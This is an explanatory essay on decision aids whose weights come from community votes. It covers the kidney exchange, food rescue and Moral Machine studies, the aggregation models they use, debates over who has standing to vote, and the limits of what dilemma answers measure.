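# Whose values a decision aid encodes when it is built from a community's votes

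## How a community's votes become the weights of a decision aid

A decision aid is software that ranks or recommends options in a morally contested choice, for a person or a machine to act on. Examples are software that ranks patients for a donor kidney, suggests which food pantry should get a donation, or would steer a car when every available path harms someone. Usually a committee or a programmer sets the priorities, but since about 2016 several research groups have tried to take them from votes. They show people hypothetical cases, record which option each person picks, and convert the answers into numbers that rank the options in new cases.

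In this literature, a dilemma is a hypothetical case in which a participant must choose between options that each have a moral downside. An attribute is a property of an option that the software may use, such as a patient's age or a pantry's distance from the donor. A weight is the number that sets how much an attribute counts for or against an option.

Turning a community's votes into a decision aid takes seven steps. Someone chooses the decision, chooses the attributes, recruits voters, shows them dilemmas, fits a model to their answers, combines the results across voters, and applies the combined result to new cases. In the simplest version, voters only answer the dilemmas. Other people make the remaining choices, each of which can change the weights.

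### Choosing the decision, the attributes and the voters

Whoever chooses the decision also sets how much the votes can influence it. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors, and an algorithm searches for the best set of trades. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the votes only to break ties, a limit the researchers set and the voters had no say in. If one plan treats three patients and another treats two, the algorithm takes the plan for three, whatever the voters think about the patients' ages.

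The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has volunteers who carry surplus food from shops and canteens to pantries and shelters. It wanted an algorithm because a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built one with the charity and framed the vote as a trade-off between equity (food for those in greater need) and efficiency (short drives).

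The next step is to choose the attributes, which participants sometimes help suggest. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Two researchers sorted the replies into categories and discarded those that the existing US algorithm already used. They kept the three most popular: age (80 mentions in favour), health behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). They dropped whether a patient has dependents, which had 18 mentions. The question had given age as an example, which the researchers concede probably raised its count. They then reduced each category to two values, so that a patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem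 or a skin cancer in remission.

In Pittsburgh the attributes came from earlier interviews with people who had a stake in the service. Lee and colleagues kept the ones that came up most often and for which reliable data existed, so a consideration that nobody keeps records on cannot get a weight.

Recruiting voters involves three groups that are easy to confuse: the target population, whose views the builder claims the weights express; the list of people the builder can reach; and the sample, the people who voted. In Pittsburgh the target population was roughly everyone affected by where the food goes. The list was the charity's staff and its email contacts among donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The sample was 23 participants, most of whom had answered an email. The people who eat the food were not on the list because the charity, for privacy reasons, held no contact details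 for them. The researchers also judged that these clients knew too little about the operation to weigh its effects on others, and relied on pantry and shelter staff to represent them. Statisticians use the term coverage bias for the error that arises when part of the target population has no chance of taking part.

The same distinctions apply to a lecturer who builds an aid from the votes of one course. The register lists every student in the course, and if most of them answer, the sample represents the course well. For any larger population, it is a convenience sample, one taken from whoever is easy to reach, even if every student answers.

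The voters then see their dilemmas, nearly always as pairwise comparisons that ask which of two options is better. Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 new workers and gave each of them all 28 pairs of the eight possible patient profiles, in random order. Half of the workers saw the two profiles in reversed positions on the screen. The Pittsburgh participants answered 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs in an hour while thinking aloud, and many later answered another 50 to 100.

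### From answers to weights

The standard model treats a choice between two options as a noisy comparison of two scores. Write x for the list of an option's attributes and w for a voter's weights. The score of an option is w·x: multiply each attribute by its weight and add up. The probability that the voter prefers option A to option B is then

P(A over B) = F( w·(x_A − x_B) )

where F is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two scores are equal. If A scores far above B, the voter almost always picks A; if the scores are close, the answer is nearly a coin toss. When F is the cumulative normal curve, statisticians speak of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make the voter's recorded answers most probable. The search is quick, because the function that the computer has to maximise has no false peaks.

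The form of the score builds in the moral assumption that each attribute adds or subtracts at a constant rate, whatever the other attributes are. The basic model therefore cannot represent a veto or a threshold unless the builder adds one as a separate attribute. Some of the Pittsburgh participants rejected their fitted models because the scores rose steadily with an organisation's size, and they did not think size mattered in that way.

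Suppose a food charity wants to weigh two attributes, the poverty rate around a pantry (in units of 10 percentage points) and the drive to reach it (in units of 10 minutes). Three voters each answer ten questions in which the pantries differ only by one unit of poverty, and ten in which they differ only by one unit of driving time. With questions this simple, the best-fitting weight for each attribute is the point at which the cumulative normal curve equals the share of the voter's answers that go one way. A voter who picks the poorer area nine times in ten gets a poverty weight of 1.28, and one who picks it six times in ten gets 0.25.

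| Voter | Chose the poorer area | Weight on poverty | Chose the shorter drive | Weight on driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry director | 9 of 10 | 1.28 | 6 of 10 | −0.25 |
| Volunteer driver | 6 of 10 | 0.25 | 7 of 10 | −0.52 |
| Dispatcher | 7 of 10 | 0.52 | 8 of 10 | −0.84 |
| Average | | 0.69 | | −0.54 |

A donation can go to one of two pantries. Pantry A is in an area with 40% poverty and is 30 minutes away, and pantry B is in an area with 20% poverty and is 10 minutes away. With the average weights, A scores 0.69 × 4 − 0.54 × 3 = 1.14 and B scores 0.69 × 2 − 0.54 × 1 = 0.84, so the aid recommends A.

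Two of the three voters would have sent the food to B, which wins by 0.54 under the driver's weights and by 0.64 under the dispatcher's. But the director favours A by 2.06, more than the other two margins combined, so averaging the three sets of weights favours A. Her margin is large partly because she gives importance to poverty and partly because her answers are consistent, and the model assigns larger weights to more consistent voters. If the builder scales each person's weights to the same overall length before averaging, the two pantries come out almost exactly level. Lee and colleagues normalised weights this way when they built average models to show to each group of participants. Somebody therefore has to decide on the voters' behalf how to combine their weights, and different rules can reverse the result.

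Some aids assign a value to a whole profile rather than to each attribute. Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers to estimate one value for each of their eight patient types, so that the values reproduce how often people choose one type over another. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much to society. This limitation does little harm in the kidney case, because the exact values hardly mattered in the simulations beyond how they ranked the patient types.

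### The voting-based system of 2018

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017; presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018) is the fullest early version of the whole process of turning a community's votes into a decision aid. The researchers argued that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down, and suggested that a machine might fall back on the aggregated opinions of many people. Their test case was a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The votes would count only if no technical solution or applicable legal rule settled the matter.

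The data came from the Moral Machine, a public website that showed visitors pairs of possible accidents and asked which outcome the car should choose. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. A vector of 23 numbers described each outcome: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 character types (such as a girl, a male executive or a dog), and how many there were in total. The website's designers had chosen the characters to study human judgement, before anyone proposed using the answers to control a car. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is contentious. It includes gender and profession but leaves out the probability and severity of harm.

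The system fits a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter, then averages the resulting 1.3 million sets of weights into one set, the summary model. The researchers added this step for speed, since a car in an emergency cannot run a million models. Ideally the summary model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the individual models generate, but that mix has no usable formula. The researchers chose the average instead because it comes closest to the voters' mean score for every possible option, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

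At run time, the car faces a handful of options and the system has to hold a vote on them. Doing this directly would mean working out what share of the electorate holds each possible ranking and then applying a voting rule. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the researcher would still have to choose among the many voting rules. The paper's main theoretical result removes both difficulties using a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b is held by at least as large a share of the electorate as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

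Most familiar voting rules treat all options alike and never penalise an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Under any such rule, if a swap-dominates b and b wins, then a wins or ties with it. If b won and a lost, we could take the surplus of rankings that favour a over their mirror images, and exchange a and b in those rankings. This can only raise b and lower a, so b would still win and a would still lose. But the new electorate is the original with the two names exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike would have to elect a, which is a contradiction.

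In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, option a swap-dominates option b exactly when a's score is at least as high as b's. The car therefore only has to score each option and pick the highest, and that option is guaranteed to win under many voting rules. Under two common rules, Borda and Copeland, the choice also stays the same when losing options are removed, which matters because the car faces a different set of options each time.

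The guarantee covers only the summary model. The theorem's electorate is artificial, generated from a single set of weights that already averages over the real voters' disagreements. In the pantry example, A would win under all these rules once the weights were averaged, even though two of the three voters prefer B. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the 2018 system, describes the summary step as a compromise made for speed, possibly with a significant loss of accuracy.

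The size of the loss depends on which tests one counts. Some used synthetic data, with invented voters whose true weights the researchers knew and with ten attributes and five options in each dilemma. The researchers first checked the learning step by comparing the winner under the learned weights with the winner under the true ones. For a group of 20 voters, the two agreed in 84.3% of dilemmas when each voter had answered 30 comparisons and in 92.4% when each had answered 100. With 20 attributes and 30 comparisons, agreement fell to 74.6%. A separate test used the true weights to measure the loss from averaging, and agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew.

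The learning step could not be checked in the same way on the real data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together in a given dilemma. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested only the averaging, on 3,000 dilemmas. The summary model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten. Both sides of that comparison use the same individual models, so it would not reveal errors in them. Such errors are a concern because each model has 23 weights to estimate from about 14 answers. MIT Media Lab's *A voting-based system for ethical decision making*, the project's web page, presents the system's decision as probably the one that would emerge from asking all 1.3 million voters, but the tests do not support a claim that strong.

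The paper itself is more careful, describing the implementation as "proof-of-concept" and accepting that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models. Its authors expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters, which is plausible for random slips but less so for a misunderstanding that many visitors shared. They also point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. This improved the prediction of individual choices on the same data.

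Noothigattu and colleagues write of the outcome preferred by their target population, which is society "as represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited in Step I". Those voters were the people who visited a website, as there was no list from which to draw them.

### Later systems, and who acts on the result

In the Pittsburgh food project, the most developed application, Lee and colleagues dropped the summary step. Because there were only 23 models and the decisions were not urgent, the software could rank every eligible organisation separately for each participant and then combine the rankings by the Borda rule, which awards points by position. This took about five seconds per donation. Kahng and colleagues call the general approach virtual democracy because predicted votes replace votes that nobody has time to cast.

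The participants also had more control than the visitors to the Moral Machine. Each could write a scoring rule by hand, compare it with the model fitted to their answers, and choose between them. Of the 15 who got that far, ten kept the fitted model and five kept their own rule. Kahng and colleagues report that the fitted models were roughly 90% accurate on pairwise comparisons. Lee and colleagues report a test on 50 new comparisons per person, in which most of the models did well, but accuracy ranged from 94% down to 56%, and a model at the low end barely represents its participant's judgments.

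The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 against 68 (0 is perfect equality, and 100 means that one organisation gets everything). The median drive was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles against 6.15. These results are simulated, so they show what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the algorithm.

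Other researchers have criticised or reused parts of the method. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) questions averaging the weights because this can give minorities too little influence. Its experiment uses models of whole countries as the voters in Moral Machine dilemmas. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that the vehicle, food and kidney systems only rank a fixed set of alternatives, and it uses language models to draft new statements that a group could accept. According to *Representative Social Choice* (2024), training language models on human judgements has the same structure, with a sample of evaluators representing humanity. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI components contributed by different people could rank options and combine their rankings as the Pittsburgh models do, though its authors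 assembled and ran their own systems centrally and did not test collective governance.

The systems differ most in what happens after the ranking. The Pittsburgh aid shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with the reasons for each and the average rank each group of participants gave it, and the dispatcher picks one. Almost all participants were glad that a dispatcher makes the final choice, since a dispatcher may know things the attributes don't cover. The car would make the decision itself, with no one in a position to object. The kidney algorithm is similar to the car in this respect, although Freedman and colleagues ran it only in simulation. Its weights enter a matching problem too large for a person to check by hand, and they substantially raised or lowered the chances of patients whose blood-type combination with their donor was already hard to place. Freedman and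 colleagues want medical experts and other stakeholders to help set the weights before any exchange uses them.

An algorithm that only makes recommendations can still determine much of the outcome. The charity's database held 380 eligible organisations when the researchers tested the algorithm, which recommends only the twelve highest-ranked to the dispatcher.

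## Who has a claim to be counted

A person has standing in a decision aid if its builder counts her judgement. Visitors to the Moral Machine had standing because they came to the website. In Pittsburgh, the charity's staff and email contacts had standing, but the people who ate the food did not. In both projects, the researchers chose who had standing before anyone answered a dilemma. The voters had no part in that choice, and it is hard to see how they could have.

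### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

If a builder held a vote to decide whom to ask, someone would first have to choose the voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In a pioneering 1983 paper on it, Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries, because a method for making group decisions presupposes the group. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) quotes this conclusion and disputes it.

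The question of who should get a vote comes up in practice. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the citizens of Great Britain had only their government to represent them. An old-style unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either border arbitrary, and both could be sincere democrats. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, although many people commute in from the suburbs.

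Usually the people who already have the vote decide who gets it next. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained it when men voted to give it to them. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that existing voters have a reason to refuse, because every new voter dilutes their influence. After the British middle class won the vote in the Great Reform Act of 1832, many of its members wanted to conserve the institutions they had attacked before.

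Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want a system to follow society's values have to make three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Society has many aggregate views, according to Baum, and these decisions determine which one the system follows. Designers have to make them at the start. Even if they built a system that could reconsider who has standing, it would do so using the procedure and the voters they had given it.

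Baum uses this against some common reasons for consulting society. Some designers would rather not make moral decisions and hope to pass them on, but choosing the voters is itself a moral decision. Others expect a crowd to judge better than one person, but that claim needs a standard of good judgement that does not come from the crowd. A third, procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. This holds only in a weaker form, because a vote can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. Baum may understate that reduction. In the kidney study, the researchers chose the voters and the attribute values, but the voters could still have ranked old patients above young ones, and the algorithm would have followed them.

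### Candidates for standing

The best-known answer in democratic theory is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and that without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they cannot control. Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. The principle also seems to set sensible limits on who gets a say. In Arrhenius's example, Icelanders have no claim to influence the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they do have a claim to influence the teachers' use of hairspray if it destroys the ozone layer.

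Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. A decision aid that ranks patients, for example, affects the old if it uses age but leaves their position unchanged if it doesn't. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) therefore replaces "actually affected" with "possibly affected", which expands the group with a claim to be counted, with no obvious limit. According to Fung and Gray, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he maintains that the range of voters could be completely unbounded in an ideal world.

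Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds both versions implausible and proposes a middle course, in which the people with a claim are those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For a decision aid, this would mean everyone who could foreseeably gain or lose from a recommendation the aid has the power to make. In a kidney exchange, that covers the patients and donors in the pool, those likely to join it, and perhaps their families. The builder needs to forecast the aid's effects before the vote, but can do so with simulations like those in the kidney and food studies.

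Dahl also noticed that the principle points towards proportional rather than equal influence, since a decision affects some people far more than others. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives a person more voting weight the more a decision affects her interests relative to other people's. They also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. In a kidney exchange, the proportional rule would give most of the influence to patients who are hard to match, because the matching weights change their chances the most. Those patients also have the strongest reason to favour people like themselves.

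A narrower answer is that everyone subject to a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray trace this all-subjected principle to Locke and Rousseau, who held that a government claiming the right to command people owes them influence over its commands. The principle keeps the electorate to a manageable size. Arrhenius argues that being legally bound is too narrow a test, because it would exclude the Danes, who are not bound by Swedish law, from decisions about the nuclear plants Sweden had on its south coast, just across the water from Copenhagen.

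It is also unclear who counts as subject to a decision aid. A patient who enrols in a kidney exchange accepts its matching rules, but a pedestrian has not enrolled in anything, and a car's software gives her no orders. A strict legal reading would therefore wrongly deny her any claim over the weights that determine whether the car hits her. A looser reading would count everyone who cannot avoid the consequences, but that is hardly different from the all-affected principle.

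Builders often turn to users and operators first, for good reasons. Operators know the daily work, answer for the results, and can ignore an aid whose rankings they find absurd. Baum's example of what can go wrong is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. The occupants benefit from speed, while almost everyone else benefits from lower energy use. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the vehicle was programmed. When the car learns only from its occupants, the people who breathe the air outside have no standing, so their interests count only if the occupants care about them.

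People who pay for a service have a claim that goes back at least to the slogan "no taxation without representation". They also have a reason to compare different uses of the money, which beneficiaries may lack. But if paying earns a vote, it is hard to explain why paying more should not earn more votes, a question Dahl raised about taxpayers. In the food rescue case, giving votes only to those who pay would also exclude the people in greatest need, who pay nothing.

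Professionals can claim standing because they know things that other voters do not. Freedman and colleagues think that whoever sets the priorities for a real exchange should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission. But they doubt that medical training helps much in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A doctor's medical knowledge gives her a claim to inform the voters, but it does not obviously give her moral judgements more weight than theirs. She may have a further claim because she has to carry out the decision.

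The general public has the advantage of distance, since most people are not waiting for a kidney and have no particular patient to favour, though any of them might need one later. The public also funds many of the services in question. But people can be indifferent to harms that fall on a few others. Arrhenius imagines that the US government plans an atmospheric nuclear test, either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. It holds a referendum of US citizens, and they choose the border. A rule that gives the vote to residents of the state would permit this. Some theorists still defend such a rule, including Song (2012), who argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the state should bound the demos, the body of people entitled to rule. A national vote on an aid's weights carries the same risk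 for the sick, since the healthy will nearly always outnumber them.

### Which answers escape the boundary problem

Arrhenius answers Whelan by distinguishing two meanings of democracy. It can be a decision method, meaning a practical procedure for reaching some goal, or a normative ideal, such as a view about the fair distribution of influence. When democracy is used as a method, the goal people adopted it for is supposed to determine who votes, not the method alone. A utilitarian, for example, would allot votes in whatever way produced the most welfare. Arrhenius suggests that democracy as an ideal already includes the all-affected principle, so the ideal itself supplies an answer.

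Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that this rules it out as an everyday procedure but thinks it can still serve as a standard for comparing procedures. This defence is reasonable, and it suits decision aids better than states because the builder of an aid recruits new voters anyway, while a state cannot easily assemble a new electorate for each law.

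The all-affected and all-subjected principles stop the regress because they identify people by their relation to the decision, so no earlier vote has to name them. A builder can also find users in a log and payers in a ledger, but they are there because of earlier decisions about who could buy the car or fund the service. Counting professionals requires a body that licenses them. Counting the general public requires a border, and the parties in Northern Ireland disagreed about borders, so this answer, though appealing, is the most exposed to the boundary problem. Escaping the regress is not enough to justify a criterion, however, because an arbitrary rule, such as giving the vote to everyone born on a Tuesday, would also escape it.

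### Choosing the voters to get the result

Because the question of whom to count has several defensible answers, a builder can pick the one that yields the weights she already wanted. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as altering society's aggregate values to get an outcome one prefers. He distinguishes changes to a system's design from changes to the population it draws on. At the design stage, a builder can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or group voters the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts.

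Others can later change the result without changing the rules, by changing who is there to be counted. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans. A second country then kills everyone in the first, and the system follows the values of the survivors. Baum also argues that past genocide reduced the number of Indigenous people, who tend to place more moral value on nonhumans and future generations, so a vote of the living gives those values less weight than they might otherwise have had. Milder methods include telling opponents the wrong polling day and refusing employees time off to vote.

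Manipulation at the design stage is a more realistic worry than open conflict over a system such as a food charity's algorithm, because manipulation can look like good practice. Baum says that the few existing AI systems of this kind are used mainly for research. A hospital that expects patients to favour an expensive treatment, for example, could consult taxpayers instead and defend the choice by citing their legitimate claim to a say. Baum describes such a move as choosing an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. An outsider who saw only the finished weights could not detect it.

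Baum counts some manipulation of the electorate as good, such as the campaign for women's suffrage. He offers three ways to tell good manipulation from bad: whether the society's existing collective decisions, such as its laws, permit the change; whether it improves the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation; and whether it is right under an independent ethical theory. Extending the vote to women improves the rules on standing. Killing opponents doesn't make those rules worse if only living people have standing, so the objection to it has to come from the law or from an independent theory. This is why Baum thinks builders need an ethical standard that does not come from aggregating people's values. For standing, he suggests the all-affected and all-subjected principles as starting points.

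### People who cannot vote

Baum notes that roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that elections exclude them because they are considered unable to make reasoned judgements about whom to vote for. He thinks this may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future generations are at greater risk. Studies typically find that people value future benefits less than present ones, so living voters can favour fast cars that leave later generations with pollution.

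Having interests may not be enough to qualify for a vote. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democratic procedures express the agency of a people, so only agents can take part, and that some of those who have interests are not agents. For example, an infant with failing kidneys has an enormous stake in an allocation rule but no opinion about it. This is a good reason not to poll infants, but it does not show that a builder may ignore them. Fung and Gray point out that people can have weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a legal requirement that decision-makers review the effects on them. A proxy can also vote on someone's behalf, although the builder must then decide who appoints the proxy and how to find out what that person would have wanted.

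In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö maintains that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the principle does not require anyone, including the builders of a decision aid, to involve them. A familiar argument is that large policies change who is born, so the people who eventually live under them would not otherwise have existed. Many readers will find it hard to accept that polluting the planet does not affect the people who later live on it.

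Most decision aids raise a more ordinary version of the problem. An exchange that uses the same weights for fifteen years will apply them to adults who were children at the time of the vote. The voters in the kidney study also saw only patients aged 30 or 70, so they could not express a view about a child who needed a transplant.

### Patients or the public in health valuation

Health economists have argued for decades about who should be counted, because a health service that cannot fund every treatment needs a common measure of benefit. Many services use the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies each year of life by a value for the patient's state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to set this value is to ask people how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in that state. An answer of eight gives a value of 0.8.

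Countries differ in whose values they use. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, uses values from the general public. Swedish guidelines have preferred values from people living in the health state being valued.

The public has a claim because its members fund the service and any of them may need it. Most do not know which illness they will have, so they have little reason to exaggerate the burden of one disease. Patients can reply that they know what the illness is like. A healthy person who imagines dialysis tends to focus on what she would lose and overlook how far people adapt. Defenders of public values answer that adaptation can include lowering one's hopes, and that a health service should not treat a loss as smaller because the patient has learned to put up with it.

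The gap between how patients and the public value a health state can be large enough to change priorities. In the 1970s, David Sackett and George Torrance found that members of the public valued life on dialysis at about 0.4, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), while dialysis patients valued it at about 0.55. If a service can either restore one dialysis patient to full health for a year or keep another alive on dialysis for a year, the public's values favor the first option, by about 0.6 to 0.4, and the patients' values favor the second, by about 0.55 to 0.45.

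| Whose values | Gain from a year in full health instead of on dialysis | Gain from an extra year of life on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Dialysis patients | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The public's values favour the cure, while patients' values favour the extra year. If patients have the vote, extending their lives therefore gets more priority and curing them gets less, which is probably not what most people expect when they call for patients to decide.

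The all-affected principle does not clearly favour the patients over the wider public. Under a fixed budget, money spent on dialysis can't be spent on other diseases, so the affected group includes every patient who competes for the funds. Over a lifetime, that is nearly the whole public. The patients' strongest claim is that they know things the other voters don't. That supports telling the public what patients report before asking for its values, but it may not support replacing the public's values with the patients'.

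### Paid online workers and the kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues counted the judgments of people with no evident connection to kidney disease. The 289 online workers who compared patients each earned a dollar for a task that took seven minutes on average. They ranged in age from 19 to 70 and in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and together they made 8,092 comparisons.

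The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the answers into one score per type of patient. If two types have scores p and q, then under the model, the chance that a voter prefers the first is p / (p + q). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
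| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most, but under the model about two in three voters would still give the kidney to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank rather than to a 30-year-old who drank frequently and had once had cancer. Voters penalised frequent drinking more than a past cancer, perhaps because they saw drinking as a choice. Patients whose drinking contributed to their illness might well disagree, and the study did not set out to recruit them.

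The researchers then ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching, with and without the scores derived from the votes as tie-breakers. The exchange matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered the pool either way. Without the scores, each of the eight types of patient had roughly the same chance of a match, about 62%. With them, the exchange matched pairs with the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as pairs with the lowest. Almost all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, those in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

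It is hard to find an account of standing that would entitle these voters to set priorities for a real exchange. They did not run the exchange, use it or fall under its rules. The researchers did not choose them for medical knowledge, or for having paid taxes or insurance premiums that fund transplants, though some may have. They would qualify under Goodin's "possibly affected" standard, since anyone's kidneys can fail, but so would nearly everyone else on earth. Hultin Rosenberg's narrower version would probably exclude most of the voters, but it would give a strong claim to the type O patients, whose chances the scores changed the most.

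The general public is the best fit. The workers can stand in for the public only if they resemble it, and Freedman and colleagues warn that they may not. Their wide range of ages and political views does not make them representative. A defender could still argue that using them has an advantage, because few of them had anything to gain.

The researchers present the study only as a proof of concept. They note that the committees behind existing exchanges often set the weights in an ad hoc and opaque way, so the workers' votes can at least be inspected. They also admit that it is not immediately clear which mix of stakeholders should set the weights for a real exchange. The US organ network has faced the same question in its own weighting exercises. Even a well-chosen mix might not give the weights authority over a patient who rejects them.

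## What a vote on a dilemma measures

After choosing the voters, a builder still has to decide what their answers mean. A person who picks one patient over another on a screen may hold a settled conviction, may be guessing, or may dislike both answers and pick one because the survey requires it. The recorded vote is the same in each case. This makes it hard to tell how much the choice of voters matters. If students and patients produce different weights, the builder can attribute the difference to the choice of voters only if it is larger than the change she would see from asking the same students again a week later or in different words.

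### First reactions and corrected judgements

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who had to decide at 3 a.m. which of his patients would get a deceased donor's kidney. He had only a few minutes, which was too little time to read the charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. His answer was a first reaction. His considered judgement would be the one he reached after reading the files and thinking the matter over. Even that may rest on a mistake or on favouritism, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a decision aid to predict what they call his corrected judgement, the one he would reach if he were informed, rational and impartial. The online workers in the kidney exchange study averaged at most 15 seconds a choice, so their votes were probably closer to first reactions.

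The idea of correcting a public's judgement has a precedent in US law. Thurgood Marshall, a Supreme Court justice, argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test such a claim by giving some participants more information than others, measuring how far the answers shift, and estimating what the less informed participants would have said with the same information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest looking for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine attributes and checking whether a voter suddenly puts great weight on one attribute when there are many. They would reduce bias by hiding race, religion and similar attributes from the voters, then checking whether the finished model still favours one group. They had not tested all of these methods when they wrote.

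Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the voters themselves decide what counts as a correction, because nearly everyone accepts that moral judgements should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. This is convincing for factual mistakes, since a voter who thought that dialysis cures kidney disease would presumably want to revise her answer. It is less convincing for bias, which they define as the influence of something that should not affect the judgement. They take the list of such things from surveys in which the vast majority of participants said that race, religion, wealth and several other attributes should not affect who gets a kidney. If a voter sincerely believes that wealth should count, the model would correct her answer by a standard she rejects.

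Their participants disagreed about dependents, mental health and criminal records, so the surveys supply no shared standard for those attributes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also concede that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable view that an attribute matters more in some contexts than in others. In these contested cases the researchers decide, which gives a builder another chance to steer the weights towards the result she wants. Publishing the weights before and after the correction would make this harder to hide.

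### When the survey leaves out an answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose which group a car should spare, and could not answer that the car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the US and the UK, sampled to roughly match each country on age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,129 had to choose whom the car should be programmed to kill, for example men or women. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

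The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide pattern. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Under the standard model, the pooled forced answers would give "is a woman" a weight of 1.16, almost as large as the pantry director's weight on poverty in the earlier example. But when people could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did, which means they wanted that weight to be zero.

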